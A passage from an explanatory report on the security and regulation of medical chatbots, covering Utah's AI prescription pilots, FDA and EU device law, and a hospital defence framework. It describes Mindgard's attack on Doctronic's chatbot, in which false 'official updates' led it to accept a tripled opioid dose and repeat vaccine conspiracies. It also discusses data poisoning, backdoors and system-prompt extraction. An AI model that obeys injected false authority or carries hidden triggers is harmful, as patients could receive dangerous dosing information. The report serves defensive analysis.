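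Counting by group improves on the original rule. Under that rule, the first 250 patients might nearly all have wanted statins and antidepressants, and the system could then have started renewing blood thinners on its own with hardly any evidence about them. But the groups may be too broad. The contract's drug list has nine classes, and the cardiovascular class contains more than 40 drugs. If the state uses these classes as its groups, 250 cardiovascular cases spread evenly would include only about six for each drug. Even if all six were free of errors, an error rate as high as 39% would remain plausible for that drug. Results for one statin are some evidence about another, so each drug doesn't need 250 cases of its own, but renewing a diuretic can go wrong in quite different ways from renewing a cholesterol drug.

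The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physician notices every harmful renewal. If physicians noticed only half of them, the limit would double to 2.4%. The limit applies only to the version of the system that the physicians reviewed. Doctronic's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so the system may change after it passes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor whose commentary TechTarget quotes, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. The state could require a new round of reviews after each significant update.

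Sampling in phase three would detect common faults, but slowly. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are harmful. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one harmful renewal, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. A physician would probably see one within a few months, but by then most of the affected patients would have been taking the drug for weeks.

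### Mindgard's test of the public chatbot

In January 2026, the security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's free public chatbot. Its researchers presented false information as official updates and got the chatbot to repeat conspiracy theories about vaccines, accept three times the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin as standard, and describe methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the same method could also influence the medical summaries the chatbot writes within the same session. A false summary could be more dangerous than a false chat reply, because a clinician may mistake a tripled dose in it for the patient's real prescription.

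Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy described the company's targets as "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career". Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when a weakness sounds alarming. Doctronic's response still gives some reason to take the findings seriously. Mindgard reported the flaws on January 23 and got an automatic message two days later that the issue was resolved. It wrote back on January 27 that the flaws remained and it planned to publish. By Mindgard's account, Doctronic's support system then closed the ticket again.

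Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that the Utah programme has strict rules on which medicines are eligible, and that all of the company's programmes exclude controlled substances regardless of what appears in a conversation or a generated note. The state concluded that the pilot's safeguards greatly reduce the risk to "typical users", and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs.

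They are right about OxyContin and methamphetamine. Neither is on the permitted list, so a chatbot that accepted a false claim about them still couldn't send a prescription for either to a pharmacy through the pilot. But the permitted list includes drugs that can do serious harm, such as apixaban. The state's remark about typical users also misses the purpose of a security test, which is to find out what an unusual user can do.

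Mindgard found that the company's public model was easy to mislead, but it didn't test the Utah service, which has its own website. The findings therefore don't show whether someone could fool the service's identity check, label reader or prescription lookup, or whether a manipulated conversation could produce a renewal that a physician would approve. If the pilot uses the public model for its interviews, its safety depends heavily on the other checks.

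### Agreement with honest patients

The state's 91% agreement rate comes from people who happened to request renewals, nearly all of whom probably answered honestly. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt at manipulation, and every attempt works. A run of 250 requests would then have a 78% chance of containing no attempts. Even if it contained one and the physician spotted it, agreement would fall by less than half a percentage point. The agreement rate would therefore be almost the same however easy the system was to manipulate.

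Ordinary errors are random, but a manipulator can look for the one weakness that doesn't show up in the average, try again after a failure, and tell others what worked. The phases are also public, so anyone who wants to abuse the system has a good reason to wait until a physician no longer checks each renewal first. In phase three, a single fraudulent renewal would have only a 5% to 10% chance of review.

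Physician review may not be a strong defence even in phase one, because physicians seldom notice when a chatbot is steering them. A reviewer who reads the patient's own answers and the dispensing record is more likely to notice than one who reads only the chatbot's summary.

Many dishonest patients could simply lie to the chatbot, without needing to manipulate the model. Someone who wants to stay on a blood thinner despite bleeding can answer "no" to the question about bruises. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) mentions the worry that people with addictions might manipulate the system to get drugs. Excluding controlled substances removes most of the motive, though the original list included butalbital. For the remaining drugs, patients who lie mostly endanger themselves, and they could lie to a human doctor too. A doctor with their laboratory results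 might notice the lie, which is another argument for giving the system access to full records.

To measure resistance to manipulation, Doctronic would need authorised testers to request renewals that the system should refuse, using invented patients, and then count how many reached a dummy pharmacy. If none got through in 250 attempts, the same 1.2% limit would apply, but only to the kinds of attack the testers had tried. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic does ongoing adversarial testing. Publishing the results for the Utah service would answer Mindgard better than pointing to the pilot's rules.

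### Nolla Health and stricter conditions

In October 2026, Utah announced three more medical pilots. One is with Nolla Health, whose app will treat mild to moderate acne. It scores the acne using photographs of the face from five angles, then chooses a cream or other topical treatment from a short list. Unlike Doctronic's system, it may start a new prescription. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, called acne "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

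The oversight also comes in phases, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes:

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs | Start or renew topical acne treatments |
| Review before the pharmacy | One physician | Two physicians |
| Condition for less review | 250 prescriptions in the drug group, benchmarks and state approval | At least 95% agreement, no missed hard stops and state approval |
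| Final level of review | 5% to 10% of renewals a month | At least 10% of cases |

A hard stop means the patient isn't eligible for the drug and the app must refer them to a physician at once. Nolla's terms are stricter at every stage, even though the wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than the wrong blood thinner. This is partly because starting a treatment takes more judgement than continuing one. The state has probably also learned from the dispute over Doctronic.

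The biggest improvement is the pass mark. Doctronic's original contract lists measures such as agreement with physicians but sets no minimum for any of them. If Nolla's 95% minimum had applied to Doctronic's recommended renewals, Doctronic's score of 91% would have kept it in phase one. A fixed minimum is also harder to relax quietly when a company is eager to move to the next phase.

Separating hard stops from ordinary disagreements is also sensible, because an overall agreement rate can obscure the few cases that matter most. If 20 patients in 1,000 should be refused and the app misses all of them, it can still agree with physicians 98% of the time. But a record of no missed hard stops is weak evidence if few ineligible patients use the app. If only ten do and the app stops all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The state could ask testers to pose as a few hundred ineligible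 patients, including some who hide the reason they are ineligible.

Two physicians help most if they decide separately, because physicians who read the same persuasive summary tend to miss the same bad prescriptions.

Another of the new pilots, with the company August AI, is closer to Doctronic's because it also renews existing prescriptions. It begins with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148. According to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, the state has added clearer rules on liability, better links to patients' medical records and outside evaluators. Those evaluators could run the tests with invented patients if the state asks them to test for manipulation as well as medical accuracy.

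## What regulators require of medical chatbots

Utah could waive its own licensing rules for Doctronic's chatbot, but not federal law. Whether federal law is an obstacle depends on whether the chatbot is a medical device. The maker of a medical device has specific legal duties to keep it secure, while the maker of any other chatbot has far fewer, even if a fault in it would harm a patient just as much.

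### When a chatbot is a medical device

In both the United States and the European Union, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Regulators infer this intention mainly from what the maker claims in its instructions and advertising. How people actually use the product matters much less, so a general assistant can answer thousands of questions about symptoms without being a device. The usual position is as follows:

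| Chatbot | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant for any kind of task | Not a device | Not a device |
| Wellness bot that encourages sleep or exercise | Free of device rules if the risk is low | Not a device |
| Patient-education bot that explains a disease in general terms | Not a device | Not a device |
| Bot that recommends treatment to patients | Device | Device, and usually high-risk AI |
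| Bot that recommends treatment to clinicians | Not a device if it meets four criteria | Device, and usually high-risk AI |

A chatbot's regulatory status can change as its maker adds features. If a patient-education chatbot starts asking a patient for her blood-pressure readings and telling her to double her dose, it is recommending treatment. A disclaimer that its replies aren't medical advice probably wouldn't change that.

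The four criteria in the last row come from a US exemption for software that helps clinicians make decisions. Two limit the data the software may use, which rules out software that analyses medical scans, for example. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) quotes the other two. The software must give its recommendations to a healthcare professional, and it must let that person independently review the basis for them, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Doctronic's chatbot probably wouldn't qualify, because the company wants it to renew prescriptions before any physician has looked at the case.

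The last criterion protects patients only if clinicians can spot a bad recommendation by reading the reasons for it, which the physicians in Barrit and colleagues' experiment often failed to do.

### The FDA's lighter approach of 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed its policy on software that gives a clinician a single recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still interprets the law as making such software a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate". The FDA hasn't defined this phrase. A chatbot that recommends adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction would presumably qualify, but one that names a single antidepressant when several would do might not.

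Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* goes further and says that single-recommendation software is not a device at all. Covington's reading is safer for companies, because the FDA could withdraw its leniency without a change in the law. In Arnall Golden Gregory's example of where the exemption ends, software may estimate a patient's future risk of heart disease from established data such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it becomes a regulated device if it uses unvalidated data or predicts an imminent event.

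The FDA updated its wellness policy on the same day. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that certain wearables that monitor the body non-invasively are now exempt from regulation. A chatbot that comments on a user's readings may also be exempt, as long as it encourages healthy habits and doesn't diagnose.

Wellness and treatment are hardest to separate in mental health. A chatbot that suggests breathing exercises after a stressful day is a wellness product, while one that a company offers as a treatment for depression is a medical device, but the two may hold very similar conversations. In November 2025, the FDA's outside advisers on digital health discussed mental-health devices that use generative AI. The advisers can't make rules, so their discussion didn't change companies' duties.

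People in crisis also use chatbots labelled as wellness products. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a wellness chatbot with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 users a week whose conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### Section 524B

In the United States, a chatbot that is a medical device will nearly always be a "cyber device" too. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*) defines a cyber device as one that includes software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA considers a device with a USB port able to connect to the internet.

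The section took effect on March 29, 2023. It requires the maker to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release. The plan must include coordinated disclosure, in which outsiders can report a flaw privately and the maker repairs it before the details become public. The maker must also keep the device and related systems secure, patching known vulnerabilities regularly and critical ones immediately, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the product's commercial and open-source components. Won and Shapiro (2023) noted in *It's the Law Now* that from October 2023 these requirements would be on the checklist the FDA uses to decide whether to accept an application for review.

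The duties in section 524B apply only to a company that submits a device to the FDA before selling it. Some low-risk devices don't need a submission, so the section doesn't cover them.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to meet these requirements. The current version dates from February 3, and DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the changes as minor. The recommendations aren't binding, but a company that doesn't follow them has to satisfy the law another way.

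The FDA advises makers to start with a threat model, which describes what could go wrong across the whole system and what would prevent it. It should cover suppliers and software updates, and assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter messages on it. A chatbot maker who followed this advice would have to consider attacks like the one Lee and colleagues simulated on patients' messages. The FDA also asks makers how a single attack could harm many patients. With a chatbot, one poisoned document might be enough, because the server could retrieve it for everyone who asks the same question.

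The FDA warns that companies can't calculate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents. It recommends that they assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness.

When somebody discovers a flaw in a common component, the maker can use the software inventory to check quickly whether its product contains that component. The inventory is less useful for a rented language model because, although it can name the model, the developer may change the model without telling anyone, and the name won't show a new susceptibility to prompt injection.

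The FDA recommends testing how the product handles malformed and unexpected inputs, searching for default or easily guessed passwords, and trying to combine several small weaknesses into a serious one. It also recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product. Their report should state how independent they were of the developers, how long they spent and what they found. If the testers came from outside, the maker should submit their original report. After release, testing should continue at regular intervals, for example every year.

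Such tests would probably have revealed the open store of conversations that Madrid-García and Rujas found. But the chatbot they studied only answered questions about a disease, so it may not have counted as a medical device, and its deployer may not have had to meet any of these requirements.

The plan for handling vulnerabilities after release should state who is responsible, which sources they will monitor, how long a patch will take and how the maker will inform customers. It should also describe how outsiders can report a flaw.

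The FDA's guidance suits chatbots least well when the model changes. When a maker submits a modified device, the FDA asks for full security documentation of changes that may affect cybersecurity, such as a new login method. It asks for much less when changes are unlikely to affect it, such as a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections the same. This works for a heart monitor, but a chatbot's new model might follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored, even if the surrounding software stays the same. It would be safer to treat every new model as a change that may affect security.

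### Two laws at once in the European Union

The EU does not generally exempt software because a clinician reviews its output. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Devices in these classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI devices that need this assessment, as the vast majority do, automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

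The maker must then comply with both laws. The MDR already requires monitoring after sale and protection against unauthorised access, and the AI Act adds duties specific to AI. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts to alter its behaviour, including poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection fits the last description. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance while it is in use. For a chatbot, the plan could include a weekly check for drift.

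Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. The same law sets an earlier date, December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as some kinds of biometric identification. The postponement covers the chapter that contains Article 15 and the definition of a high-risk system. Article 72 is in a different chapter but concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice it should start to apply on the same day.

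Trade associations had asked for medical devices to follow the device rules alone, and the European Parliament had proposed something similar. The final law made that change for machinery but kept medical devices under both the device rules and the AI Act. As a concession, the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027 where the AI Act's duties can be lighter because product law already gives equal protection. The duties it can limit include those in Article 15 but not those in Article 72. Taylor Wessing says the dispute may continue because a separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework.

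The Omnibus also gives chatbot makers an incentive to launch early and then avoid major updates, including ones that would make their chatbots safer. A device on the market before August 2028 can stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The EU's data-protection rules apply regardless of when the AI Act's requirements take effect. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act leaves those rules unaffected. A patient-education bot that leaks conversations can therefore break EU law even if it is not a medical device.

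### A framework for hospitals

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards for any language model used in a health service, whether or not it is a medical device. It divides the work between developers, hospital IT staff, clinical committees and clinicians, while the medical device laws place most duties on the maker. The paper is a viewpoint that argues from other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

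Before deployment, the developer documents where the model and its training data came from. The hospital's IT staff check this and test the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. A clinical committee then tries the model on realistic cases and works with the IT staff to limit it to a well-defined task.

To illustrate the later steps, suppose a nurse asks an assistant to prepare a patient's discharge. The software first verifies her identity and checks that she hasn't made too many requests. It screens her message, and any notes from other clinics, for prompt injection. If the model then tries to change the patient's medication list, separate code checks whether the assistant has permission. A clinician must approve the change before it takes effect, and a final filter checks the text that the nurse receives.

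Some of these steps have much better support than others:

| Step | Support | Closest duty for a device |
|---|---|---|
| Check the origin of data and model | Evidence of the danger; judgement that records reduce it | Software inventory (US), Article 15 (EU) |
| Test for backdoors and clinical reasoning | Evidence that standard tests miss poisoning; judgement that reasoning tests catch it | Security testing (US), Article 15 (EU) |
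| Verify users and limit requests | Long-standing security practice | Login controls (US), MDR security rules (EU) |
| Screen inputs | Evidence that attacks work; filters catch only some | Threat testing (US), Article 15 (EU) |
| Restrict actions and filter replies | Strong for permissions, weaker for filters | Access controls (US), Article 15 (EU) |
| Require a clinician's approval | Mostly judgement, with some evidence against | Human oversight under the AI Act (EU) |
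| Keep monitoring and retesting | Mostly judgement | Vulnerability plan (US), Article 72 (EU) |

Alber and colleagues, in a study cited by Goh and colleagues, found that poisoning one training token in 100,000 with false medical information made a model more likely to write harmful text. The poisoned models did about as well as others on standard tests. Anthropic's researchers found that backdoors can survive the usual safety training. Neither study shows that better records would have prevented the problem, although they would help a hospital trace it.

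Goh and colleagues expect a poisoned model to become detectable when it has to reason through a complicated case. They offer no experimental evidence for this, and a model with a backdoor could reason well until the trigger appears.

Their advice to keep passwords and patient data out of system prompts has firmer support. They cite an experiment on ten models in which an attack over several turns raised the average success rate for extracting confidential text from 17.7% to 86.2%. Permission checks need less experimental support because ordinary code enforces them.

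Goh and colleagues call the clinician's approval the most critical step, but it has the weakest support. Barrit's results suggest that approval may add little protection when the recommendation has been manipulated. It works better for actions, such as changing a medication list, that the clinician can check against something the model didn't write.

The framework also depends on its layers failing independently. Suppose someone makes 1,000 attacks, the input and output checks each miss 30%, and clinicians accept 49% of those that reach them, as in Barrit's experiment. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, 90 attacks reach a clinician and about 44 succeed. If both checks miss the same 300 attacks, about 147 succeed. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that health services still need to test the framework in practice. Those tests should measure how much the layers' mistakes overlap.

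Most of the testing in their checklist falls to the hospital itself. Madrid-García and Rujas's eight expectations, by contrast, include an audit by outsiders.

### Should outside review be compulsory?

The FDA's changes in January favour lighter rules, and National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links them to the US administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation. The best argument for lighter rules is that they protect access to care. If regulation made automated prescription renewals too expensive, some patients who have no regular doctor might go without their medicine. Strict rules could also drive patients from a specialised chatbot that a hospital has tested to a general assistant that no regulator has reviewed as a device.

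If a company finds a way to block a new attack but must wait three months for approval, its patients are exposed to a known weakness in the meantime. Section 524B partly avoids this by requiring companies to patch critical vulnerabilities urgently.

The case for compulsory review is that companies are poor judges of their own security and patients can't judge it at all. Patients who used the leaking chatbot, for example, had no way to check its privacy claims. A company that tests thoroughly also has higher costs than a careless competitor, and its customers can't see the testing they are paying for.

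Neither US nor EU law guarantees that outside testers will try to attack a medical chatbot before patients use it. The FDA considers third-party testers necessary only in some cases. The EU's notified bodies are independent, but the technical standards they would use to assess AI are late, which is one reason for the postponement to 2028.

The case for compulsory outside testing is stronger than the case against it, provided that companies don't have to wait for it before every update. They could release an update as soon as it passes their own automated tests, and outsiders could test the service once a year. A fault introduced by an update at a random point in the year would last about six months on average before outsiders could find it, so the automated tests would still have to catch most faults.

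Cost is a more serious objection. If a test costs $20,000, a company with a million patients pays two cents per patient, while a patient organisation with 500 pays $40. Small organisations would probably need a subsidy or a cheaper, simpler test.

The duty to test should also depend on what a chatbot can do and what data it holds, regardless of its intended use. A chatbot that stores patients' conversations or can change their treatment would need an outside test, but one that only displays fixed leaflets wouldn't. Under this rule, the leaking chatbot would have needed a test even if it wasn't a medical device. General assistants would be difficult to regulate this way because they also store what patients tell them, and a rule broad enough to include them would cover most chatbots in public use.
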